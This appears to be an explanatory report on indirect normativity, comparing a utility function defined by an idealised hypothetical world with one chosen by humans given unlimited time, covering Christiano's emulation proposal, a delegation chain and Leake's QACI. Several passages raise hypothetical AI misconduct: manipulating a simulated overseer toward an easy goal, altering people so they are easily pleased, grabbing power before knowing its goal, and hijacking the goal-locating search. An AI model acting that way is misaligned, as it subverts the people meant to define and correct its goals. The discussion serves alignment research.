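# Could an idealised world choose a better utility function than humans with unlimited time?

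## The question and the choices being compared

Indirect normativity is an approach to giving a powerful AI its goals. The designers describe a procedure that would find the goals, rather than writing them down, and build the AI to pursue whatever the procedure would find. In some proposals, the procedure is an imagined history in which a civilisation with ample resources and no danger facing it thinks for as long as it likes, then settles what the AI should pursue. This idealised world serves only to define the goal, and nobody ever creates it.

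If the definition works, the goal it picks out might be better than, as good as, or worse than the one actual humans would choose with unlimited time and no risk of catastrophe. The usual argument for these proposals instead compares the idealised world with humanity as it is now, short of time and in some danger. The idealised world can much more easily come out better in that comparison.

### Utility functions

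The goal in question usually takes the form of a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, so that an agent can prefer outcomes with higher numbers. Actions rarely lead to one outcome for certain, so the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the expected utility of the action:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

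Suppose an agent's utility function assigns 100 to humanity thriving and 0 to humanity dying out, and these are the only two possible outcomes. Plan A leads to thriving with probability 0.9, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. Plan B leads to thriving with probability 0.6, so its expected utility is 60, and the agent picks plan A.

The exact numbers matter once there are three outcomes. With only two, any function that ranks thriving above extinction also picks plan A. Suppose a third outcome, in which things go on forever much as they are today, is worth 70, and plan C guarantees it. An agent choosing between B and C takes C, because C has an expected utility of 70 and B has 60. If the programmer had written 50 instead of 70, the same agent would take plan B, which has a 40% chance of extinction.

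All of this can apply even to an agent that doesn't store its utilities as numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, pointed out in a June 2004 mailing-list message that the original mathematics started from decisions and derived wants from them. If a set of decisions obeys certain axioms of consistency, expected utility can summarise it. An AI could also have a utility function built in. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* considers this second kind, a future AI whose utility function encodes value for states of affairs. It sets aside agents that only maximise a reward signal, because such an agent may seize control of the signal.

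### Why writing one is hard

A short description of a goal leaves out most of what its author meant. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of an AI trained to make humans smile, which might end up with a utility function it could satisfy by covering the solar system in tiny smiley faces. A longer list of principles can have the same problem. Yudkowsky imagines human values as a sum, U1 + U2 + U3 and so on, with one component for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. If programmers managed to transfer the first ten, even roughly, their AI would still give no weight to U11 through U245. It might, for example, protect everyone from harm by taking away their liberty.

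Nobody can copy the function out of a human head either, because people have no "utility function slot" to read, as Joe Carlsmith puts it in *On the limits of idealized values*. Their preferences can also be inconsistent. If someone prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, no assignment of numbers to the cities fits those preferences.

Even if present values were transcribed perfectly, they might be wrong. Yudkowsky notes that racially segregated buses are within living memory, and asks what people a little further in the future will find barbaric about us. The philosopher William MacAskill similarly argues, in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, that we don't know enough about the best possible future to aim straight at it, and that locking in today's best guesses risks preserving errors nobody can yet see. For a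 utility function that a powerful AI will pursue indefinitely, this problem is at least as serious as the smiley faces, because better engineering might fix the smiley faces but would not reveal which of the engineers' moral opinions are mistaken.

### Specifying values by a procedure

Indirect normativity tries to get round both troubles. Pablo, in *Indirect normativity*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts it with direct specification and gives a typical case: the AI's values are whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano writes the idea as a formula in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. He assumes that some utility function probably describes his preferences, doubts that it has a simple specification, and is certain that he doesn't know it. So he defines it by reference to himself:

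U(w) = how good I would judge the world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

An AI can act on its best estimate of the reflection's verdict without running the reflection, much as an executor carries out a vague will. Some estimates are easy, such as the guess that the verdict on human extinction would be unfavourable. Specifying the reflection precisely enough for a machine is a separate and harder problem.

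These proposals descend from coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in a 2004 paper of the same name. It starts from an example in which a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because that is what he would ask for if he knew the facts. Most people would be happy to give Fred box B.

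Yudkowsky then makes the question harder by supposing that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asking him how to write the code of a benevolent AI. Fred would need years of education to answer, and would have to settle moral questions that he can't yet ask. Different possible Freds would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of those Freds as himself. "What Fred would want" is therefore no longer a simple fact, as it was in the box example.

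Coherent extrapolated volition extends the same idea to all of humanity. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It acts where these extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and settled the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a confused, minor preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and settled preference of 10%. Yudkowsky also considers how unpredictable an extrapolation is, how far it contradicts itself, and how hard it would be to explain to the people it started from. He writes that if our remote descendants have an 80% chance of prizing cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, that is a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. If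 the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, the young AI should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

Before the paper came out, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused a pleasant arrangement to live under with a device for finding out which arrangement people want, and that the rules about degrees of agreement belonged mainly to the first. He calls extrapolated volition itself an "initial dynamic", a process that works out what humanity would replace it with, which might be a different AI, a constitution, or nothing. The designers therefore don't have to get everything right, but they still have the difficult task of building a starting point good enough to correct the rest.

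### Humans who are in no hurry

The benchmark for judging the idealised world's choice is unhurried humans, meaning actual humanity choosing a utility function for itself with unlimited time and no risk of catastrophe. The closest idea in the literature is the long reflection, which comes from MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord's book *The Precipice*, as *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* summarises it, divides history into stages. In the present stage, which began in 1945, humanity lives under constant threat of extinction. Ord puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred for the twentieth century and one in six for the twenty-first. MacAskill imagines a later period, if humanity survives this one, in which those risks have fallen to practically nothing and people can work out what is worth doing before they do anything irreversible.

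Estimates of how long this should take range from centuries to millions of years. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* collects several: centuries or more (Ord), perhaps tens of thousands of years (Hilary Greaves and colleagues), thousands or millions of years (Wei Dai), and perhaps a million (MacAskill). In another interview, excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, the speaker suggests hundreds or thousands of years of moral reflection, because humanity might otherwise take its errors along as it spreads to the stars. The benchmark of unlimited time exceeds all of these estimates. It also lets people spend the time as they like, which may include educating themselves, reforming their institutions or running experiments that take a thousand years.

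Humans with unlimited time could still make mistakes, though. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to MacAskill that if moral progress is a random walk and present values are good by luck, another thousand years might well make them worse. MacAskill replied that moral progress isn't a random walk in general, because good arguments have some influence on what people come to believe, though he thinks that influence is weak. The long reflection is supposed to give it time to work before anyone locks in a set of values. Nobody knows whether good arguments would prevail over fashion and factionalism, even in a million years.

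Others dislike the whole idea of a long reflection. The economist Robin Hanson calls it "a spectacularly bad idea" in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, and *The long reflection as the great stagnation* describes what could go wrong if people attempted it, including ways they might carry it out badly. Objections that humanity could never eliminate extinction risk or agree to wait don't affect the benchmark, because it assumes that humanity has done both. The objection that humans would end up with bad values after reflecting for millennia does affect it. If that objection is right, an idealised world could more easily choose a better utility function than those humans would.

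### Three claims

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) set out what he believed was the first precise specification of a goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI could pursue it without caveats and not obviously cause a disaster. He reasoned that humanity, living under the threat of catastrophe, does better to work on surviving than to settle the philosophy before committing to such a definition. It can leave the philosophy to a hypothetical emulation, which is a computation that behaves as a particular person's brain would, placed in an imagined environment with powerful resources and all the time it needs.

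He did not recommend using the result. He wrote in the essay that it was not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, and when he presented it he warned that one would not want to run an AI with the values it lays out. He claimed that the proposal was precise, which lets critics say exactly what is wrong with it. Calling the result "not obviously terrible" is a much weaker claim than calling it good, and weaker still than calling it better than anything we could have chosen.

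At least three different claims can hide behind the thought that someone with more time should decide:

- The delegation claim: the idealised world would choose better than we would today, under time pressure.
- The parity claim: the idealised world would choose as well as unhurried humans. It would make as good a choice as we could have come up with ourselves, had nothing rushed us.
- The superiority claim: the idealised world would choose better than unhurried humans.

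If delegates had to write their country's constitution tonight because an army was a day's march away, they would leave gaps, such as forgetting to provide a way to remove a president. They would clearly be right to hand the job to a commission in a safe country abroad, which would have years to spend and would remember the clause. But the commission wouldn't necessarily write a better constitution than the delegates would have written with the same years of peace. With that time, the delegates would have noticed the missing clause too, and they might even have done better, since they know things about their own provinces that foreigners could miss. The delegation claim can therefore be true even if the superiority claim is false.

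In symbols, let N be the quality of the choice we would make now, H that of unhurried humans, and W that of the idealised world. Delegation says W > N, parity says W = H, and superiority says W > H. If time and safety improve human choices at all, so that H > N, then parity and superiority each imply delegation. Delegation implies neither of them. With N at 40 and H at 90, a W of 70 is a large gain over choosing today and a large loss against waiting, if waiting were possible. (The letters assume a single scale on which to mark all three choices. Whose scale that should be is itself in dispute.)

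Christiano's motive supports only W > N. His hypothetical thinker has the advantage of being free from the emergency, but humans with unlimited time are free from it too, by definition. An argument that the idealised world would choose better than those humans needs a further advantage that actual people could not gain for themselves in unlimited time.

The rest of this report is about the parity and superiority claims, and the possibility that the idealised world falls short of both. Delegation comes up only where an argument for it is mistaken for an argument for a stronger claim. That mistake is easy to make because few authors defend superiority outright, and much of the case for it is reconstructed from premises they hold for other reasons.

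## How a world that never existed could define a utility function

A definition can pick out one exact answer even if nobody ever works it out. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a post on a personal blog, gives the example of the number of primes below 2^(2^100). No computer will ever count those primes, but there is a definite number of them, and mathematicians can estimate it quite well. Similarly, indirect normativity requires the designers to describe a hypothetical world precisely enough for there to be a fact about what its inhabitants would decide, and it requires an AI that can make good guesses about that fact.

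Christiano made the first detailed attempt in 2012, and he and his colleagues made a quite different one in 2021. Tamsin Leake, of the research organisation Orthogonal, developed a third in 2022 and 2023. The attempts differ in who chooses the utility function, and so in how closely the choosers resemble humans with unlimited time.

### One person with an unlimited computer

Christiano's 2012 proposal, which he summarised for the LessWrong forum in *formalizing value extrapolation*, defines the emulation and its imagined environment with two mathematical objects, H and T.

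H is a mathematical description of one person's brain. The designers collect a large amount of data about the brain, for example from scans, and define H as the model that best explains the data. T is a computer with unlimited speed and memory. The designers don't have to build it, because the mathematical definition of a Turing machine already specifies what it would output for any program. U, the utility that the AI tries to maximise, is the final output H would give after typing programs into T and reading the results for as long as it likes.

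Specifying H is harder than it sounds, because many models fit any finite set of scans. One of them might match the person perfectly up to the last scan and behave like someone else from then on. To rule out such models, the designers can prefer simple ones. The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. One common way to use it gives every program that reproduces the data a weight that halves with each extra bit:

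weight of a program = 2^(−length in bits)

A program 10 bits longer than a rival gets about a thousandth of the rival's weight. Describing a sudden switch to someone else's behaviour takes extra bits, so a model of the person without the switch should get more weight than one with it.

However, the simplest program may not be a model of the person. In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) considers a universe that runs on short, deterministic laws. The shortest way to reproduce someone's brain scans might then be to simulate the entire universe and point to the scanner. That program would get every scan right, but it would not provide a separate model of the person to place in front of T.

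Another hazard is that someone with far more computing power could be simulating the person. The simulator could predict what the scans will show, or control the results by altering the person's surroundings, without the person noticing. The definition might then pick out a human whose answers a stranger controls. Changes to the simplicity measure might solve one or other of these problems, but Christiano did not have a general fix.

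Even a perfect measure would leave the designers with choices to make. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* lists whose brain to use, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. It also considers whether to model hunger. Hungry people are less charitable and reason worse, but knowing what hunger feels like may be part of why people care about others who suffer. If these choices strongly affect the result, designers who meant to leave ethics to H have already decided part of it themselves.

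H starts out alone, but Christiano expected H to use T to make a pleasant place to work, and then a community of colleagues. They might be copies of H, emulations of other people, or people from simulated worlds like Earth. They would have unlimited computing power and no deadline, and nothing outside could threaten them. They would also know that they were in a hypothetical situation, since anyone who finds an infinitely powerful computer on their desk can work that out. Christiano remarked that this discovery would change his own views about how much people in hypotheticals matter.

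One mundane practical problem is that if H accidentally starts a program that never stops, T freezes for ever and produces no output. The designers could have T stop any program after, say, a million years, but H might eventually have good reason to run one for longer, so a fixed limit won't work for the whole process.

Christiano's U is a single number that the AI tries to make as high as possible, rather than a utility function that rates every possible world. Although the number follows from a definition, the AI can affect it because H can use T to simulate the AI and the real world around it, look at what the AI does there, and output a high number if the results are good. The people inside could therefore control the AI in some detail, for example by giving a high number only if it replaces itself with an AI of a different design.

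A participant in the discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation* compared this to a trade. The people inside the hypothetical world care about our world but can't affect it. The AI can, but it cares only about the number they return, so it makes our world good in exchange for a high number.

Another participant warned that if H studies a simulation of the AI, the AI can influence H through what its simulated self does, and might try to get H to settle on a goal that is easy to satisfy. The reply was that H shouldn't look at the AI until H knows how to do so safely. That seems fair, since H has as long as it needs to find out, but it relies on H seeing the danger in time.

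### A chain of future selves

The 2012 definition requires an AI to reason about someone in circumstances that no human has ever been in. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, replace that person with people who might actually exist. The paper is mainly about how to train an AI to report honestly what it knows. In an appendix, they suppose this problem is solved, at least for questions with clear answers, such as whether a person is alive or has eaten. They then explain how such answers could be used to define a utility function that covers even the far future, which involves things that people today don't have the concepts to ask about.

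You can't judge a civilisation a million years away, but you can judge how far you'd trust the person you might be tomorrow. The procedure relies on the second kind of judgement:

1. The AI considers many possible futures, which depend partly on what it does. You compare the people in those futures who could make the next judgement for you, mostly versions of yourself a day from now, and pick the one whose decisions you'd trust most. Call this person H1.
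2. H1 picks H2 from the same set of futures, H2 picks H3, and so on. H1 doesn't exist yet, so the AI has to predict the choice.
3. After a great many steps, the chain reaches a final delegate, Hlimit. The AI chooses what to do now by predicting how much Hlimit would like each action.

Suppose the AI locks your door tonight in one future and leaves it unlocked in another. If tomorrow's you has eaten in the first future and missed a meal in the second, you'd probably pick the first, even with no opinion about the long-run consequences of locking the door. If you were about to die, or thought someone else would decide more wisely, you could use another person, or even a machine, in place of tomorrow's you.

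This is a simplified version. Real futures are uncertain, so each person would pick a probability distribution over delegates. Each person would also have a say in how the world should go, instead of leaving that entirely to Hlimit. As the delegates became wiser, they would form views about the far future that you can't form today.

The people in this idealised world have time, whatever wisdom they gain along the way, and an AI that protects them as advantages over us, but they have no infinite computer. Christiano and colleagues assume that an AI can keep people safe and fairly happy while it gathers resources for them, and that it's acceptable for the AI to do only the basics while people work out what they want. They also assume that both the AI and the people can match or improve on the paper's reasoning about the situation.

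Small errors could add up over the chain. If each daily handover had a one in a thousand chance of going permanently wrong, the chance of getting through the first thousand days would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Christiano and colleagues accept this kind of risk because people already run it in ordinary life, where their choices each day affect who they become the next. They seem to see whether the chain ends somewhere good as essentially the same question as whether humanity would end up somewhere good without AI. If they're right, the chain should choose about as well as humans with unlimited time. It consists mostly of humans living on under an AI's protection, and it would be surprising if they chose much better.

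When a reader asked why he had changed the 2012 version, Christiano gave two main reasons. The first was that an AI might be able to gain power and still be unable to reason about a definition as abstract as U. The second, which worried him less, was that the people in the 2012 version were so unlike real people that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. The chain relies on everyday predictions about humans and on predictions about the future that any AI seeking power would have to make anyway. Both should be easier for a powerful AI. Ideally, he wanted nobody in the chain to be able to look around and conclude that their job was to determine a utility function.

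Christiano's second reason counts against the idea that the idealised world would choose a better utility function. That idea depends on the hypothetical people differing from real ones in some helpful way, and he treats such differences mainly as a source of error.

The same reader doubted that the new predictions would be easy. The chain might pass through futures that the AI considers very unlikely, and an AI can gain power without being good at predicting those. Hlimit will also be busy with life in the far future and won't have an opinion about what an AI should do today. We could put a copy of Hlimit in a virtual room and explain the situation, but the copy would then know that it wasn't in the real world, which is what Christiano wanted to avoid.

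Christiano replied that he had in mind delegates very similar to the people who will really exist, and that each need only say what they want their own future to be like. If the AI can't give them what they want, it goes back and considers a different future. He admitted that the strong form of this probably doesn't work. People might become wise enough to see that something in their past went wrong but still keep quiet, because correcting the mistake would mean they never existed.

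An AI might also find it easier to change future people so that they are easily pleased than to serve them well. Christiano and colleagues would therefore have each future evaluated by someone who doesn't live in it, so that manipulating its inhabitants into being content wouldn't raise its rating.

### Replacing a recorded question

Leake's proposal is the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. Orthogonal's *the qaci alignment plan table of contents* lists it as, among other things, a way to implement the long reflection or coherent extrapolated volition. QACI starts from a stretch of time in a real person's life.

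The user's computer records about a gigabyte of random data, for instance from a webcam, and saves it in a file that Leake calls the question. The user then has a limited period, perhaps a day, to write an answer. The AI's goal is defined by the answer the user would have written in that period if the file had instead contained the words "what should the utility function be?", followed by enough blank space to make it the same length. What the user actually writes doesn't affect the goal.

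The AI can use the random data to find this particular user in a very large universe, because the same gigabyte will almost certainly never occur twice by chance.

A day is far too short to settle what a utility function should be, so the user can answer with a mathematical expression that refers back to the same procedure. The user might make a little progress and then write, in effect, "the answer is whatever I would have written if the file had contained these notes". In the next round, the same user opens the file at the same moment, finds the notes, adds to them and passes them on. The user can pass on only about a gigabyte (roughly a billion characters) each round and remembers nothing else from earlier rounds, but the number of rounds is unlimited. The user can also start several rounds at once, or describe an entirely different process of reflection and hand over to that.

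This idealised world contains one ordinary person, the user, and anyone the user can reach in time, living through the same short period over and over. The familiar surroundings remove one of Christiano's worries about H. Unlike us, the user has unlimited attempts and can build any computation into an answer. But the user has a very poor memory compared with humans with unlimited time, and nobody in this world lives through a thousand years of history unless the user invents a way to arrange it.

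Leake and Persson turned the procedure into mathematics. With the notation slightly simplified, their core formula is:

QACI(α, γq, ξ, q′)(πr) = sum over γr of Loc(α, Futureα(γq(q′)), Sign(πr, q′), ξ)(γr)

The symbols mean the following:

- α is a hypothesis about how the universe began and how it develops.
- q′ is the replacement question, and πr is one candidate answer to it.
- γq is a way of locating the original file in that universe. Given q′, it returns the state of the world in which the file contains q′ instead.
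- Futureα(γq(q′)) is a probability distribution over what happens after the replacement.
- Sign(πr, q′) is the candidate answer with a signature in front of it. The signature is a long code that depends on both the answer and the question, and it takes a lot of computation to produce.
- ξ is information that different searches can share, such as how to read a particular laptop's memory from a description of the physics.
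- Loc searches those futures for the signed answer and gives a weight to each way of locating it. Each such way is a γr.

A candidate answer therefore scores highly if a correctly signed copy of it is easy to locate in the futures that would have followed the replaced question. Leake and Persson then read each answer as mathematics and rescale the results' weights so that they add up to 1. If there are only two results, with weights of 0.03 and 0.01, their rescaled weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

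Loc uses a simplicity measure over pairs of programs, giving more weight to shorter and faster pairs. In each pair, one program splits the state of the world into the file and everything else, and the other puts them back together with new contents in the file. This improves on the 2012 definition because a file is an exact string of bits, so nobody has to specify mathematically where a brain begins and ends.

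Someone could still hijack the search by creating their own copy of the file, inside a simulation for example, so that Loc finds the copy and takes the answer from there. To make this harder, Leake and Persson have Loc select the world-states that fit best in time, and they require that nobody can easily produce the signature. They still treat failures to locate the right file as a serious concern.

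QACI also refers to itself, which causes a logical difficulty. If the user answers every yes-or-no question with "the opposite of whatever this procedure returns", neither yes nor no is a consistent result. One critic argued that the user's answers must therefore be written in a language too weak to describe the whole procedure. A hierarchy of languages, each able to refer to those below it, might avoid the problem, but there would then be a different QACI for each level.

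Orthogonal describes QACI as half of a larger programme, with the other half being an AI that takes a formal goal as input and pursues it. Leake and Persson believed that their version had most of the critical details, though they marked some parts as provisional. Leake has also mentioned a second version that would not use the random file and would identify the user as whoever is interacting with the AI's computer.

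As of late 2026, the other half, a way to make an AI pursue the formula, is still missing. Developers train the leading AI systems on text, examples and rewards, and cannot type in a formula for the system to pursue. Christiano's 2012 definition faces the same obstacle. The delegation chain avoids some of it by using an AI's answers to ordinary questions, but those answers must be honest even where nobody can check them. All three constructions exist only as definitions.

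### Rating actions instead of worlds

In Leake and Persson's version, the replacement question asks for "a good scoring of actions". The result is a function that gives each of the AI's possible actions a number between 0 and 1. This isn't strictly a utility function, since it rates actions rather than outcomes.

Christiano argues for the same change in his essay on Arbital. To use a rating U(w) of whole worlds, an AI has to calculate

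E[U(w) | do(a)]

which is the expected rating of the world if the AI takes action a. To give this expression an exact meaning, someone has to decide which probabilities to give to possible worlds, and what it means to suppose that the AI takes an action that it may not in fact take. These are difficult problems in decision theory, and a mistake built into the AI could be permanent. Christiano's alternative is

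U′(a) = how good I would judge the action a to be, after an idealised process of reflection

The AI picks the action with the highest expected U′. It still has to handle uncertainty, but its designers no longer have to commit to one decision theory, because they leave that choice to the people doing the reflecting. Christiano also suspects that U′ is easier to define. A possible world is vast, and we might have to change a great deal before we could judge one properly, whereas the AI's next action is comparatively familiar.

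The people doing the reflecting now have to understand the consequences of each action, but Christiano doesn't think this is very demanding. They only need to understand them as well as the AI does, since a consequence the AI can't foresee won't affect its choice. He is less sure that every advanced AI could work this way. Some designs might depend on maximising a rating of worlds, and U′ might not be an adequate substitute.

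Orthogonal also had a practical reason. A fairly weak AI that scores actions could do something modest, such as writing readable advice on getting through the present period of danger, without having to seize enough power to reshape the world.

The kind of rating produced makes little difference to the comparison with unhurried humans, because rating an action requires views about its outcomes. Those views can be better or worse than the ones unhurried humans would reach.

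### Acting on an answer that nobody can compute

An AI might seem unable to find out its own goal, because it can't run someone's brain for a million years on an infinite computer or replay the same day billions of times. One sceptic in the 2012 discussion thought the proposal was about as sensible as building a city on the moon to work on global warming there. The sceptic argued that people should work out what to do themselves instead of leaving it to imaginary people on imaginary hardware.

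The usual reply is that the AI can act on an estimate, like the executor of a vague will. We can be fairly confident that H would object to torture without simulating H, and an AI that reasons as well as we do could reach the same conclusion.

Suppose an AI has narrowed the hypothetical answer down to three candidate utility functions, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It can take a bold action or a cautious one:

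| Action | Candidate 1 (0.6) | Candidate 2 (0.3) | Candidate 3 (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The bold action has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) + 0.1 × 0 = 0, so the AI takes the cautious one, even though the bold action is better under the candidate it thinks most likely. The AI also has a reason to learn more. If it could find out before acting which candidate was right, it would be bold in the first case and cautious in the other two, and its expected utility would rise to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.

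The AI doesn't always choose the cautious action, though. If all of candidate 1's numbers are multiplied by ten, candidate 1 on its own still describes the same preferences. But the bold action now has an expected utility of 60 − 6 + 0 = 54, against 30 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 32 for the cautious one, so the AI takes the bold action. The definition therefore has to put the candidates on a common scale, and the scale affects how careful the AI is. QACI's scores all lie between 0 and 1, which stops any one candidate from outweighing the rest with enormous numbers. It's still unclear whether a 0.9 from one candidate means the same as a 0.9 from another.

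Leake and Persson leave open how to combine the candidates. They consider a plain average and a bargaining method that might make it harder for some candidates to gain influence by threatening others. A critic proposed picking one hypothesis at random and following it alone. If 5% of the hypotheses lead to a hostile answer, this gives a 95% chance of a benign AI, whereas an average always gives the hostile answers some influence. But picking at random also loses the caution in the example above. The AI would follow candidate 1 with probability 0.6, and would then take the bold action despite the 30% chance that candidate 2 is right.

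All of this assumes that the AI starts with sensible probabilities. A sceptic in the discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation* tested this assumption by varying Christiano's definition. The sceptic replaced the brain scans with a cryptographic hash of them, a code from which nobody can in practice recover the original data, and defined H by a search for the scans that match the code. The definition still picks out the same person. We can still say that this person would object to torture because we know where the code came from, but an AI that had only the formula could not. The AI therefore can't always follow our reasoning, even if it is very good at reasoning in general.

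A defender answered that the AI could notice how well humans predict one another and borrow their methods, or ask them. The sceptic objected that the AI would need a usable model of humans before it could borrow anything from them, and it might not have enough computing power to build one. This worry is now partly outdated, because language models learn a great deal about what people object to from human writing, and an AI that started from one wouldn't have to reconstruct human psychology from brain scans. It would still have to work out that the person in the formula is one of those humans.

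Another problem is what the AI does before it can make good guesses about its goal. More computing power would help it work out its goal, whatever the goal is, so it might begin by taking over everything in reach. One participant in the 2012 discussion thought that an AI clever enough to see the use of taking over would also see that it should do so without hurting anyone. That works only if the AI learns that its goal forbids hurting people before it learns that power is useful, and the usefulness of power is probably easier to learn. A reader of Leake's proposal had the opposite worry, that the AI might never be sure enough of its goal to do anything, as if it chose the cautious action in the example every time.

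The delegation chain needs the least guesswork. The AI only has to keep humans safe, gather resources useful for many purposes, and wait for humans to decide how to use them. Christiano and colleagues don't expect it to predict the opinions of distant future people in any detail, but it can be fairly sure those people won't want to be powerless. Such an AI hardly relies on the hypothetical answer, because real people work most of it out as they go. The closer a construction comes to this, the less its idealised world differs from unhurried humans, and the less room there is for either to choose better than the other.

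## The case that an idealised world would choose better

The inhabitants of an idealised world would need some advantage besides time and safety to choose better than humans with unlimited time. They might have more computing power than any real civilisation, make many separate attempts at the question, have nothing to gain personally from the answer, start with values that evolution had not distorted, or try out ways of living and then undo them.

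None of the proposals' designers combines these premises to argue for the superiority claim. Christiano wanted a goal that was not obviously terrible, and Yudkowsky wanted to stop today's programmers from writing their own morality into an AI. The premises come from various authors, some of whom recommend something quite different.

### More computation than the universe allows

Even people with unlimited time, who could always build another computer, probably couldn't do unlimited computation. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argue in *Universal Limits on Computation* that the accelerating expansion of the universe limits how much information any civilisation could ever store or process. The expansion carries distant matter out of reach, so a civilisation can draw on only a finite region, however long it waits. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009), which discusses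 their result, puts the accessible energy at 1/64 of the total now inside the horizon that the expansion creates.

Processing a bit of information also has a minimum cost in energy, which depends on the temperature T. With k for Boltzmann's constant and E for the available energy,

bits processed ≤ E / (k × T × ln 2)

A civilisation could process more bits with the same energy by waiting for the universe to cool. Suppose the temperature halves at each stage, and the civilisation spends half as much energy as in the stage before. It then processes the same number of bits at every stage, and can continue for ever on a finite amount of energy. *Universe creation on a computer* points out that something like this may be possible in an ever-expanding universe. If the expansion keeps accelerating, however, the temperature never falls close enough to zero, and the civilisation eventually runs out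 of energy.

Christiano's emulated person, H, doesn't have this problem, because H's computer exists only as a mathematical definition. H could rerun human history ten thousand times from 1700, with small changes, and count how often slavery is abolished. That would help show whether abolition depended on good arguments or on luck. H could also keep a record of every moral argument anyone had ever made, and consult any number of copies of the best thinkers.

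It is less clear how much of this H would need. Seth Lloyd calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 elementary operations on 10^90 bits in its history. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10^16 operations a second, which is only a guess, ten billion people thinking for a billion years would perform about 3 × 10^42. A real civilisation could do a great deal more thinking than that before reaching physical limits.

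The idealised world would run out of computation sooner on a problem that required exhaustive search. Four hundred yes-or-no moral questions have 2^400 possible combinations of answers, or about 2.6 × 10^120, so checking every combination would take more operations than Lloyd's figure for the whole universe. But choosing good values doesn't look like this kind of problem, because moral disagreements, such as those about abortion, don't usually come from a lack of memory.

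The extra computation also improves the definition more than it improves the AI's actions. The AI runs on a real computer and acts on its best guess about H's verdict. If H reached that verdict through a search that no physical machine could finish, the AI might be unable to guess it.

Giving humans unlimited time but limited computation is also somewhat arbitrary. Krauss and Starkman point out that if consciousness is a form of computation, the physics that limits computation also gives every civilisation a finite lifetime. The benchmark already ignores the limit on lifetime, so anyone who wants to keep the limit on computation needs to explain why only that limit should apply.

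### Many separate attempts

Actual humanity has only one history, but an idealised world could contain 101 civilisations that work on the same question without knowing of one another, and it could adopt the answer most of them reach.

The mathematics comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published what people now call the jury theorem in 1785. As *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) recounts, he used it to argue that a decision is more likely to be correct if more people take part. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each civilisation finds the right one with probability 0.6. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least 51 of the 101 are right is

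P(majority right) = sum from k = 51 to 101 of C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k) ≈ 0.98

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k civilisations are right. With 11 civilisations the figure is about 75%, and with one it is 60%. The civilisations needn't be equally good at ethics, either. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews results showing that, under mild conditions, the majority of a large independent group is almost certain to be right if its members are right more than half the time on average.

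Separate civilisations could provide independent opinions, which time alone doesn't. Time may even make such opinions harder to get, because ideas spread. A few religions and philosophical traditions have already influenced most of the people alive, and after another ten thousand years of conversation, hardly anyone might form a view without first hearing the popular ones. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) lists deliberation and common sources of information among the causes of correlated votes, and notes that there is little point in adding voters who will all vote the same way. If all 101 civilisations make the same decisive error whenever any of them does, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single civilisation.

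A much weaker shared influence can also spoil the result. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) considers voters who sometimes follow an opinion leader instead of their own judgement. It guarantees that a large enough group succeeds if

π < Δp / (Δp + 1)

where π is the leader's influence and Δp is the margin by which the voters' own judgement favours the right answer. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 the margin is 0.2, so π has to be below 1/6. To see why, suppose the leader is wrong and each civilisation copies the leader one time in six. It then finds the right answer with probability 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5, which is no better than tossing a coin. If it copies the leader 30% of the time, the probability falls to 0.42, and the majority of 101 civilisations is right only about 5% of the time.

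In an idealised world, the "leader" could be anything all the civilisations share, such as an assumption in the designers' description of them. If H starts 101 civilisations with copies of H, they all begin with H's blind spots. The designers could use different people instead, but they can only vary the characteristics they have thought of.

The designers also have to hope that each civilisation is right more often than not. If the probability is 0.4 instead of 0.6, the majority of 101 independent civilisations is right only about 2% of the time, which is much worse than relying on a single civilisation. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* finds that, before one knows anything about the voters, the theorem is very unlikely to hold for independent voters unless the more rational ones get extra weight. The weights needn't be perfect, but to assign them the designers would need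 some idea of which civilisations reason well about ethics, and if they are mistaken they will give extra weight to the wrong ones.

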